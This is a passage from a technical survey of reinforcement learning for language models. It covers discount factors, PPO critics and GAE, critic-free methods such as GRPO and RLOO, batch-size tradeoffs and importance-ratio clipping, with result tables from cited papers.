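The best-known test of γ in this setting is in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues used PPO and their own variant, NLPO, to train GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue IMDB movie reviews in a positive tone. NLPO limits sampling to tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigns high probability. The reward came from a sentiment classifier. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model.

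In the main comparison, PPO scored 0.602 on sentiment with a perplexity of 33.8 at γ = 0.95, against 0.651 and 41.0 at γ = 1. NLPO scored 0.611 and 33.8 at 0.95, against 0.624 and 43.7 at 1. An appendix adds γ = 0.5 and gives slightly different results for 0.95, averaged over five runs:

| Method | γ | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | none | 0.489 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 |
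| PPO | 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| PPO | 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| NLPO | 0.5 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| NLPO | 0.95 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| NLPO | 1 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that sentiment is about the same with and without discounting, but that training without it (γ = 1) is unstable and makes the language less natural. They take this as evidence that a discounted token-level MDP is at least sometimes better than a bandit for generating language.

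PPO also earned more reward at γ = 1, which suggests that discounting may instead have acted as a stronger KL penalty, keeping the text closer to the original GPT-2 but lowering the sentiment reward. Every continuation had exactly 48 tokens, so the experiment could not show any effect on length, but γ could still change the balance between reward and penalty. If the log ratios are similar at every token, a γ of 0.95 makes the penalty about four times stronger relative to the reward at the first token and leaves it unchanged at the last.

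The other results only partly fit this explanation. When the same researchers removed the KL penalty from PPO, sentiment rose to 0.838 and perplexity to 41.9. PPO at γ = 1 produced text about as unnatural, but its sentiment was only 0.651. If the only change had been a weaker penalty, sentiment should have risen far more for that loss of fluency. At γ = 0.5, where the penalty dominates, the text should have stayed close to GPT-2's usual output, but perplexity rose there too. An adaptive controller also adjusted β to keep divergence near a target, which would have offset part of any shift.

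Instability fits the results better, since the standard deviation of PPO's perplexity across runs was 2.9 at γ = 1 and 0.4 at γ = 0.95. An undiscounted return depends more on distant tokens, which makes it noisier and harder for a critic to predict. The perplexity gap is large compared with the variation across runs, but PPO's sentiment gap is not. The direction of NLPO's sentiment gap depends on which of its two results at γ = 0.95 is used. The discount used is also unclear, because the paper's list of hyperparameters gives γ = 0.99 for this task. At 0.99, the first of 48 tokens would receive 62% of the reward, compared with 9% at 0.95.

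The conclusion about bandits is weaker than the result about fluency. Ramamurthy and colleagues call the γ = 1 setting "equivalent to a bandit feedback environment". This is correct for the objective, as Brown and colleagues also note. But the γ = 1 runs still used a critic, which gave each token its own advantage instead of one advantage for all 48. The experiment therefore compared two discount factors in a token-level MDP, using the same algorithms for both.

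### Why γ is usually 1

Lambert reports that γ is 1 in nearly all RLHF implementations, including token-level ones. He argues that the reward measures the quality of the whole response, so giving earlier tokens less weight would be arbitrary. He adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions with different long-term consequences.

Lambert's argument is convincing against the usual per-token decay. If a reader prefers an answer because of its first sentence, that preference doesn't imply that the first sentence deserves less credit than the last. The argument is weaker against discounting by total length, because long responses cost money and take time, and a developer may have good reason to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. Lowering γ is one way to express that preference, though with a reward model the developer would first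 have to decide which score counts as zero.

### Experiments with γ below 1

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that discounting was still largely unexplored as a lightweight way to control length. The main recent experiments come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and their results depend on how the trainer applies γ.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on math problems, with responses of up to 14,336 tokens. They gave each kind of reward its own discount factor and tried 1, 0.999 and 0.99. One reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Another was a small penalty applied directly to repeated passages.

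A low γ worked well for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the tokens around the repetition. For the correctness reward, a low γ made the model worse, as it switched approaches more often and quickly abandoned any that did not seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues call this "short-term thinking" and suspect that too few tokens before the answer received any reward, so the model did not learn to value useful intermediate steps. Their explanation is consistent with the size of the discount, since with a γ of 0.99, a token 1,000 steps before the end receives 0.004% of the reward.

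Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by discounting the response as a whole. If a response contained K reasoning tokens, they multiplied its correctness reward by γᴷ and trained with GRPO, so the method is a bandit whose reward depends on length.

Their theory explains why this need not reduce accuracy. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average length of the correct responses. For γ close to 1, the discounted objective is approximately:

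J ≈ p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

When γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the best policy has the highest available accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses. Ayoub and colleagues prove this for any finite set of policies when the reward is 0 or 1.

This threshold's distance from 1 depends on the problem. Suppose one policy answers correctly 80% of the time using 200 tokens, and another 79% of the time using 150. At γ = 0.9999 their discounted values are 0.784 and 0.778, so the more accurate policy has the higher value. Lowering γ to 0.999 changes the values to 0.656 and 0.681, so the policy with shorter responses has the higher value.

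The experiments mostly follow the theory:

| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

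The shorter responses are good evidence that discounting can remove unnecessary text. The equal accuracy is partly a result of selection, because Ayoub and colleagues took the discounted settings that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training and chose the one with the shortest responses. When they varied γ on a smaller model, lower values shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. AMC 2023 is a short competition test, so the ten-point gain on it is weak evidence that discounting makes models more accurate.

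They also found that a policy pushed to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they added a KL penalty toward a reference model that they refreshed during training. They exempted the final answer and its formatting from the discount. Without that exemption, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

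An alternative to discounting is to subtract a fixed penalty for every token. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty as equivalent to discounting in their setting, while Fatemi and colleagues consider it worse, because a model may stop early to limit the penalty instead of solving the problem. A fixed penalty lowers the return of a long wrong answer more than that of a short one, so when a correct answer is unlikely, the model does best to stop at once, whereas discounting leaves a reward of 0 at 0 whatever the length. Fatemi and colleagues still advise against a low γ, since the reward for a correct answer that requires a very long chain of reasoning may be discounted too heavily to influence the early steps.

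Other recent work uses discounting in less familiar ways. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) reduces the weight of later tokens, whereas discounting from the end of a response reduces the weight of earlier ones. Each token's weight is exp(−α · H), where H is the sum of the policy's normalized uncertainty at every position so far, so the weight falls fastest where the policy is most uncertain. With α at 0, the method is ordinary GRPO. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses γ to predict how much text remains. It assigns a reward of −(1 − γ) to each token, so the return is −(1 − γⁿ) when n tokens are left. This return is always between −1 and 0 and proved easier to predict than the raw token count.

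## Value functions over partial responses

In the contextual bandit, each prompt has one value, the average reward of the policy's responses to it. In the token-level MDP, every prefix also has a value. If a model solves a math problem 40% of the time, the prompt's value is 0.4, but the value might rise to 0.7 after a good first step and drop to 0.05 after an arithmetic slip. The prompt's value is enough to judge whether a response did better than average, but with prefix values a trainer can also locate the tokens that raised or lowered the expected reward.

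RLOO and GRPO estimate a prompt's value by averaging the rewards of several responses. Doing the same for every prefix would take far more sampling, because a 1,000-token response has 1,000 prefixes, and almost none longer than a few tokens will come up again. PPO instead trains a critic to predict each prefix's value. Much of the practical disagreement between the bandit and token-level views is about whether this critic is worth having.

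### How PPO trains its critic

The critic is usually another copy of the language model. It starts from the fine-tuned model or the reward model, and its final layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Its output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a finished response gives a prediction for every prefix.

A round of PPO training then goes as follows:

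1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The critic predicts the value of every prefix in every response.
3. The trainer combines the predictions and the rewards into an advantage for each token.
4. The trainer updates the policy, making tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
5. The trainer updates the critic to bring each prediction closer to the reward that followed.

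The last step usually minimizes the squared error (V̂(s_t) − G_t)², where V̂(s_t) is the critic's prediction at prefix s_t and G_t is the total reward from that point on. With a terminal reward R and no discounting, every prefix of a correct solution gets a target of 1, even one that ends just after a mistake the model later fixed. These targets are right only on average. To predict that a certain kind of prefix succeeds 30% of the time, the critic has to learn from many similar prefixes, some with a target of 1 and more with a target of 0.

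The critic also takes up memory. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO training loads up to four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. REINFORCE and RLOO need only the first three.

### How GAE uses the critic's predictions

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is the usual way to carry out the third step. It starts from the change in predicted value at each token. With γ at 1, this is:

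δ_t = r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

If the reward is terminal, r_t is zero until the last token, where R takes the place of the next prediction. GAE then adds up the changes from token t onward, shrinking each by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for every step of distance:

Â_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose a four-token response earned a reward of 1, and the critic's predictions before each token were 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The advantages depend on λ as follows:

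| Token | Prediction before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When λ is 0, each advantage is the change in the critic's prediction. The prediction fell after the second token, so that token gets a negative advantage. When λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V̂(s_t). The second token then gets a positive advantage because the response succeeded.

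GAE is also a weighted average of simpler estimates. Suppose n tokens follow token t. For each k from 1 to n, one estimate is the change in the critic's prediction over k tokens, V̂(s_{t+k}) − V̂(s_t), with weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. The last estimate uses the actual reward, R − V̂(s_t), and has the remaining weight, λⁿ. Bootstrapping means using the critic's predictions in place of rewards that the trainer could have waited for.

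In a 100-token response with λ at 0.95, the actual reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the first token's advantage. A discount factor of 0.95 shrinks the reward by the same amount, but discounting discards the other 99.4%, while GAE gives that weight to the critic's predictions. If the critic were exact, λ would affect how noisy the gradient is but not its average.

### Where the bias enters

Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error at prefix s. Averaged over what the policy might write next, the error in token t's advantage is:

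−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) · [ e(s_{t+1}) + λ · e(s_{t+2}) + λ² · e(s_{t+3}) + … ]

The first term depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the average gradient. The errors in brackets come after the token and depend on it, so they bias the gradient. If the critic overrates responses that open with an apology, the policy will learn to apologize whether or not apologies earn more reward. At λ = 1 the factor in front of the brackets is zero, so even a poor critic can add noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it.

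In the earlier two-token example, where only AA earns a reward, the correct gradient for the first-token logit of A is 0.125. If a bad critic predicts 0.2 after A and 0.4 after B, when the exact values are 0.5 and 0, the average gradient at λ = 0 is −0.05. Training then moves away from the right token, and does so more reliably with a larger batch. The average gradient is 0.116 at λ = 0.95 and 0.125 at λ = 1.

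Setting λ = 1 makes advantage estimates noisy because each token's estimate includes the randomness of all the tokens sampled after it. A critic used only as a baseline cannot remove this noise. Lowering λ reduces it but can introduce bias, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile is an empirical question.

### The case against critics in preference training

Ahmadian and colleagues made the best-known case for dropping the critic, and unlike most later researchers, they worked with human preferences. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer users in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. They trained Llama-7B on HH only.

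They first ran PPO on Llama-7B with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell each time they lowered λ, so accepting more bias in exchange for less noise made the policy worse. They attribute this to pretrained language models having little noise to remove at the start. After the first token of a response, their fine-tuned Llama model put about 60% of the probability on its top choice and over 90% on the top 16 of its 32,000 tokens. Probabilities are far less concentrated in a robot controller that starts from random weights, and researchers designed PPO with such controllers in mind.

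PPO also clips its updates, which limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. When Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, reward did not fall and may have risen slightly. Clipping had taken effect less than 5% of the time before they removed it.

They then compared complete methods. REINFORCE used the running average of all past rewards as its baseline. Vanilla policy gradient, with its learned baseline at every prefix, amounts to PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from the datasets, and the win rate is the percentage that it preferred:

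| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Whole response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | Whole response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The comparison between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient comes closest to testing the formulation. REINFORCE's win rate is higher by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, even before counting differences between training runs, so these gaps could be due to chance. The theory predicts a near tie because the two methods have the same average gradient. This result supports the paper's claim that preference training does not need to model partial responses, but it does not show that modeling them does any harm.

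PPO trails vanilla policy gradient by much more: 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Both methods treat tokens as actions and train a second network, so the formulation cannot explain the gap. Bootstrapping might, but Ahmadian and colleagues don't give the λ for these PPO runs. The 20-point gap also comes from a run that seems to have gone wrong. Llama's responses averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO, compared with 39.1 after vanilla policy gradient and 47.2 after REINFORCE. A judge choosing the more helpful answer will rarely pick one that is a dozen words long, so I would not assume 32.0 is the best PPO can do.

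RLOO beat REINFORCE by 5.8 to 8.8 points, although both treat the whole response as a single action. A better estimate of the prompt's value, and the extra sampling it requires, mattered more here than whether the action was a token or a whole response.

### Restarting from a prefix

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) agree in *VinePPO* that critics do little for language models, but they attribute this to the critics' inaccurate value estimates. They argue that accurate prefix values would help with credit assignment. They tested this on math problems with checkable answers.

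VinePPO relies on the trainer's ability to return to any earlier state of a text by feeding the prefix to the model again, which few other environments allow. It divides each response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At each boundary, the policy samples nine continuations, and the fraction that reach the right answer is the estimated value of that prefix. The change in value across a step is the advantage assigned to every token in that step. The policy does not train on these continuations.

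With nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is a lot of noise for a single step. The estimate is unbiased, so the average gradient would be correct even with one continuation. Still, accuracy improved when Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number of continuations from one to three and then to nine.

In one of their examples, the model has to find the vertex of a parabola. The value rises by 0.2 when the model decides to complete the square and by 0.5 when it writes out the result. The other six steps have an advantage of zero. GRPO would give all eight the same advantage. Most steps in their data, like those six, had little or no effect on the chance of success.

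The VinePPO paper also compared PPO's critic with near-exact values, estimated by sampling 256 continuations from each prefix. For DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset, the critic came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, while VinePPO's estimates did so 70% to 90% of the time. For most of training, the critic was close to chance at identifying the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew toward the end of a response. The paper suggests this may be because early prefixes resemble the training data, while later ones are too varied for the critic to generalize.

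This critic nonetheless did well by the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in value. Both findings can be true if the critic mainly learned which problems are hard. That knowledge would explain much of the variance but wouldn't help the critic compare two continuations of the same partial solution, which credit assignment requires.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and on both datasets, MATH and the easier GSM8K. The extra sampling makes each training step slower, but it needed fewer steps to reach PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

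| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speedup closer to 1.9 times, so either the early steps were faster than average or the figures are rough. VinePPO also avoids storing a critic, which takes 112 GB with its optimizer for a 7-billion-parameter model.

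The PPO and VinePPO runs differ in how they use value estimates as well as in the estimates themselves, although Kazemnejad and colleagues write that only the estimates differ and that the comparison therefore isolates credit assignment. They tuned PPO carefully and found that λ = 1 worked best, so its critic served only as a baseline and every advantage still contained the final reward. VinePPO replaces the final reward with the estimated value after the step, which removes the randomness of later steps. Its gain may come partly from using values in this way and partly from their accuracy. The result is still good evidence that accurate prefix values can help. Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, and the number of restarts grows with the number of steps.

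### Critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose a reason why critics are inaccurate. An ordinary critic computes its value estimate in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Working out whether a half-finished proof will succeed may take more sequential steps than that, just as writing the proof does. They cite theoretical work that constructs decision problems whose values no such network can compute, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Those problems are worst cases, and the theory does not show that ordinary math problems are among them.

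Their experiments are more persuasive. They froze one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success from partial solutions, with ten random seeds per size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between seeds.

GenAC instead uses a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because a value depends on which policy is solving the problem as well as on the text. Mathematical ability is evidently not enough to predict how often a particular model will get an answer right, since GPT-5 with the same prompt was a poor critic, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for GenAC's trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

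Training rewarded this critic for scores close to the actual outcomes. Its error fell steadily with size and varied less between seeds. It was also better at picking the best of several next segments, though far from reliable:

| Segments to choose from | Chance | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

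The gains for the policy were smaller. After 200 steps of training on math problems with checkable answers, GenAC averaged 51.9% over six benchmarks. GRPO averaged 50.0% over three runs, and VC-PPO, a version of PPO that pretrains an ordinary critic, averaged 50.9%. Shan and colleagues describe GenAC as clearly distinguished from both, but they ran it only once, and the best VC-PPO run scored 51.2%. GenAC's lead comes largely from two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, it scored slightly below VC-PPO's average.

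GenAC also takes about 2.1 times as much computation per step as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. By the same estimate, VinePPO with four continuations per prefix would take 4.3 times as much as PPO, because the responses averaged about 2,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues point out that GenAC could save a lot of computation by scoring longer segments or training the critic on fewer of its own outputs. They did not test GRPO with the extra computation. They used λ = 1 throughout, so the better critic could reduce noise but had no bias to remove.

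### Critics that add up changes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found a different weakness: a PPO critic could not reliably tell whether a response was becoming more or less likely to succeed. They compared changes in the critic's predictions with changes in the success rate of sampled continuations, taken at several points in each response. The direction of change matched 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

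The direction of the predicted change in value matters even at λ = 1, where the change equals the difference between the advantages of two neighboring tokens. If the critic predicts that value rises after a mistaken token when it should fall, that token gets more credit than the next one. These errors cancel in the average gradient but add noise to each update.

TPPO changes what the critic outputs. With a reward of 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of one more token on that probability:

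logit V(s_{t+1}) − logit V(s_t) = log [ P(y_t | s_t, success) / P(y_t | s_t, failure) ]

Here logit V is log [V / (1 − V)], the log odds of success. If V is 0.5 and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, V rises to 0.75. The log odds at any prefix are therefore the log odds at the prompt plus one contribution per token. TPPO's critic outputs these contributions, adds them up and converts the sum back to a probability. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary critic, with no extra sampling, and each contribution gets a training signal from every later prefix.

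On math problems with checkable answers, TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points with Qwen3-8B-Base. It isn't clear that better tracking explains these large gains. In a controlled test with a fixed policy, the new critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. Such small improvements may add up over thousands of tokens, or the new critic may make training more stable for some other reason.

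### Values without a critic

It is also possible to get token-level values from the policy itself. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, use a property of the best policy under a KL penalty. With γ at 1, that policy satisfies the following equation at every token:

β · log [ π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ] − β · KL(s_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

KL(s_t) is the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at that prefix. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, so a trainer could compute it from the two models' probabilities. The advantages of a whole response add up to R − V(x), so the trainer can check them against the outcome.

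VIMPO applies this equation to a policy that is still learning. One part of its loss sums the left-hand side over all tokens in a response and pushes that sum toward the response's reward minus the group's average reward. Another part uses the left-hand side at each token as that token's advantage in a PPO-style update.

If the policy starts out identical to the reference model, every log ratio, and so every token's advantage, is initially zero. The first update comes entirely from the sum, and its gradient is proportional to the whole-response gradient with the group mean as baseline. Token-level credit appears only after the policy has changed, and it is higher for tokens whose probability has already risen. The equation guarantees that this credit is correct only for the optimal policy, not for the earlier policies during training.

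Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems with VIMPO and report higher accuracy than with GRPO on four benchmarks, with the largest gains on competition problems. VIMPO remained more accurate when they flipped a quarter of the rewards. They compared it only with GRPO, so their results don't show how it would perform against PPO with a good critic.

### How batch size changes the answer

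Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that earlier comparisons are hard to generalize from because each typically used a single batch size. A larger batch reduces noise but not bias, so it should help GRPO more than a PPO that bootstraps heavily. They tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The rest trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah (a running robot).

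They describe each method's gradient estimate with two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average estimate and the true gradient, and equals 1 if the estimate points the right way on average. The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about:

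c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000, while PPO has 0.8 and 200. With 100 responses per batch, the expected cosine is 0.30 for GRPO and 0.46 for PPO. With 10,000 it is 0.95 for GRPO and 0.79 for PPO, which can never exceed 0.8. The two methods are equal at:

B* = (c_PPO² · ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² · ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

In this example, that is about 1,200 responses. If PPO bootstrapped less and had an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 400, GRPO would need about 5,200 responses to match it.

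Longer responses should also favor the critic. Wei and colleagues show that when the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the upper bound on a plain policy gradient's variance grows in proportion to the number of actions. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. They could measure this in the control tasks because about two million simulated episodes gave them a nearly exact gradient. The cosine formula fitted the measurements closely. The critic didn't always reduce noise in HalfCheetah, where PPO's noise scale was lower than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons. PPO's alignment was lower in all of them.

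For PPO, they set λ = 1 − 1/(αT), where T is the length of the response. This keeps the weight of the actual reward in the first token's advantage roughly constant across response lengths. The weight is about 0.00005 at α = 0.1, 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.51 at α = 1.5.

The language models trained on two kinds of task, both with automatic checks. Qwen2.5-3B solved math problems in up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen3.5-4B worked as an agent in a computer terminal, running commands for up to 64 turns before hidden tests graded the result. The average test scores, in percent, were:

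| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Math | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Math | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Math | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Math | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Math | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
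| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In math, GRPO overtook the heavily bootstrapped PPO at 1,024 responses per update. It matched PPO with α = 0.5 at 1,024 and PPO with α = 1.5 at 256, but did not surpass either. In the terminal tasks, GRPO matched both PPO versions only at 2,048, the largest batch tested. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 did as well as PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, so a critic used only as a baseline can provide most of the benefit.

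The math scores are averages over three training seeds. The terminal scores come from one seed per setting, and their error bars cover only repeated testing of the same trained model. PPO's lead of about three to six points at the two smaller batch sizes is probably real, since both versions of PPO are ahead at both sizes. The tie at a batch size of 2,048 is less certain, because another seed could change any of the three scores.

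The critic saves computation when batches are small. In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 responses per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. These estimates exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Even with all of that pretraining included, this PPO run would have used less than half as many GPU-hours as GRPO. At 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

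Wei and colleagues also gave their critics information that the policy did not have. The math critic received the reference answer and a worked solution, and the critic for the terminal tasks received the grading tests and the target state. Using this information in a baseline does not bias the policy gradient, because the information does not depend on which token the policy picks next. The extra information made the math critic much more accurate late in a response. At the last token, the critic explained 97% of the variance in reward, compared with 53% for a critic without the solution.

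The better value estimates hardly improved the policy. With α = 1.5, the two critics produced policies within 0.3 points of each other on the test average. This is some evidence against the idea that better value estimates lead to better policies, though the comparison used little bootstrapping, and the two critics were about equally accurate near the start of a response. Wei and colleagues ran this comparison only in math, so the terminal results may depend more on the critic's access to the grading tests.

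The batch-size account also fits what Ahmadian and colleagues found. Their Llama runs used batches of 2,048 short responses, and Wei and colleagues would expect bias to do more harm than noise under those conditions. In a 40-token response, λ = 0.95 and α = 0.5 both give the actual reward a weight of about 0.14 at the first token, and λ = 0.5 gives it practically none. Preference training with small batches or much longer answers might work better with a critic, but the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here don't test this because they all used checkable answers. A critic for preference training would also often lack a reference solution, since there is no single correct way to write a helpful reply.

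## Importance ratios, clipping and length normalization

The bandit and the token-level MDP give the same average gradient when the responses are sampled from the current policy. In most large training runs, they are sampled from a slightly older one. Sampling is slow because tokens are generated one at a time and a batch isn't finished until its longest response is. Extra hardware can't shorten that wait, but it can sample more responses at once. Trainers therefore sample a large batch, divide it into mini-batches and update the weights after each one. With four mini-batches, the weights have changed three times before the last one is used.

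The mismatch between the sampling software and the training software exists even before the first update, because the two programs round numbers differently.

### The exact correction

Call the policy that sampled the responses μ and the current policy π. To find out how well π would do from responses that μ wrote, the trainer multiplies each reward by an importance ratio, W = π(y | x) / μ(y | x). This works because μ cancels in the average:

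Σ_y μ(y | x) · W · R(x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) · R(x, y)

The bandit formulation treats the whole response as one action, so it needs only one importance ratio. This ratio is the product W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T, where w_t is the probability of token t under π divided by its probability under μ.

The token-level MDP leads to the same correction in more steps. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact weight for token t is w₁ · … · w_t. The ratios before t account for how much more or less often π reaches the prefix than μ does, and w_t accounts for the choice of token. This weight multiplies the token's advantage under π. But the observed reward came from a continuation sampled from μ, and correcting for that requires multiplying by the remaining ratios, which gives W again.

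PPO and GRPO use only w_t, so they don't correct for changes in how often the policy reaches the prefix or in what it writes afterward. The bandit and token-level views agree on the exact correction. They differ here because trainers replace it with one that is easier to compute and treats each token separately.

They do so because W is unusable for long texts. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.0001 at every token gives a product of 1.105, a ratio of 1.001 gives 2.72, and a ratio of 1.01 gives about 21,000. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, so much of the drift cancels, but what remains grows with length. Cai and colleagues calculate that the variance of the product over t tokens is exp(tσ²) − 1 if the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For 1,000 tokens, that is 0.105 when σ is 0.01 and about 22,000 when σ is 0.1. At the larger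 variance, a handful of responses would dominate every update. Cai and colleagues found training with the exact prefix products highly unstable.

### How clipping works

PPO and GRPO also limit how far a token's ratio can move. The objective for one token is:

min( w_t · A, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. If the advantage is positive, the token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, it stops contributing once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. Clipping never blocks updates that would bring the ratio back toward 1.

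A typical ε is 0.2. If the ratio is 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, this rule clips nothing, even though the whole response has become about 21,000 times as likely. Removing clipping did no harm in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference training, where responses were short and the policy changed slowly. Later research mostly concerns responses that are thousands of tokens long and have checkable answers.

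### The token objective as a first-order approximation

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why correcting each token separately can work at all. The paper comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Write each token ratio as w_t = 1 + δ_t. Multiplying out the response ratio gives:

W = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + Σ_{i<j} δ_i δ_j + …

If every δ is small enough, the products of two or more can be dropped, leaving 1 + Σ_t δ_t. The reward does not depend on the weights, so the gradient of R · W becomes:

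R · Σ_t ∇w_t = R · Σ_t w_t · ∇log π(y_t | s_t)

This is the policy gradient with a separate ratio for each token. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective. For 1,000 tokens with equal ratios, it does as follows:

| Ratio at every token | Exact response ratio | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2 |
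| 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |

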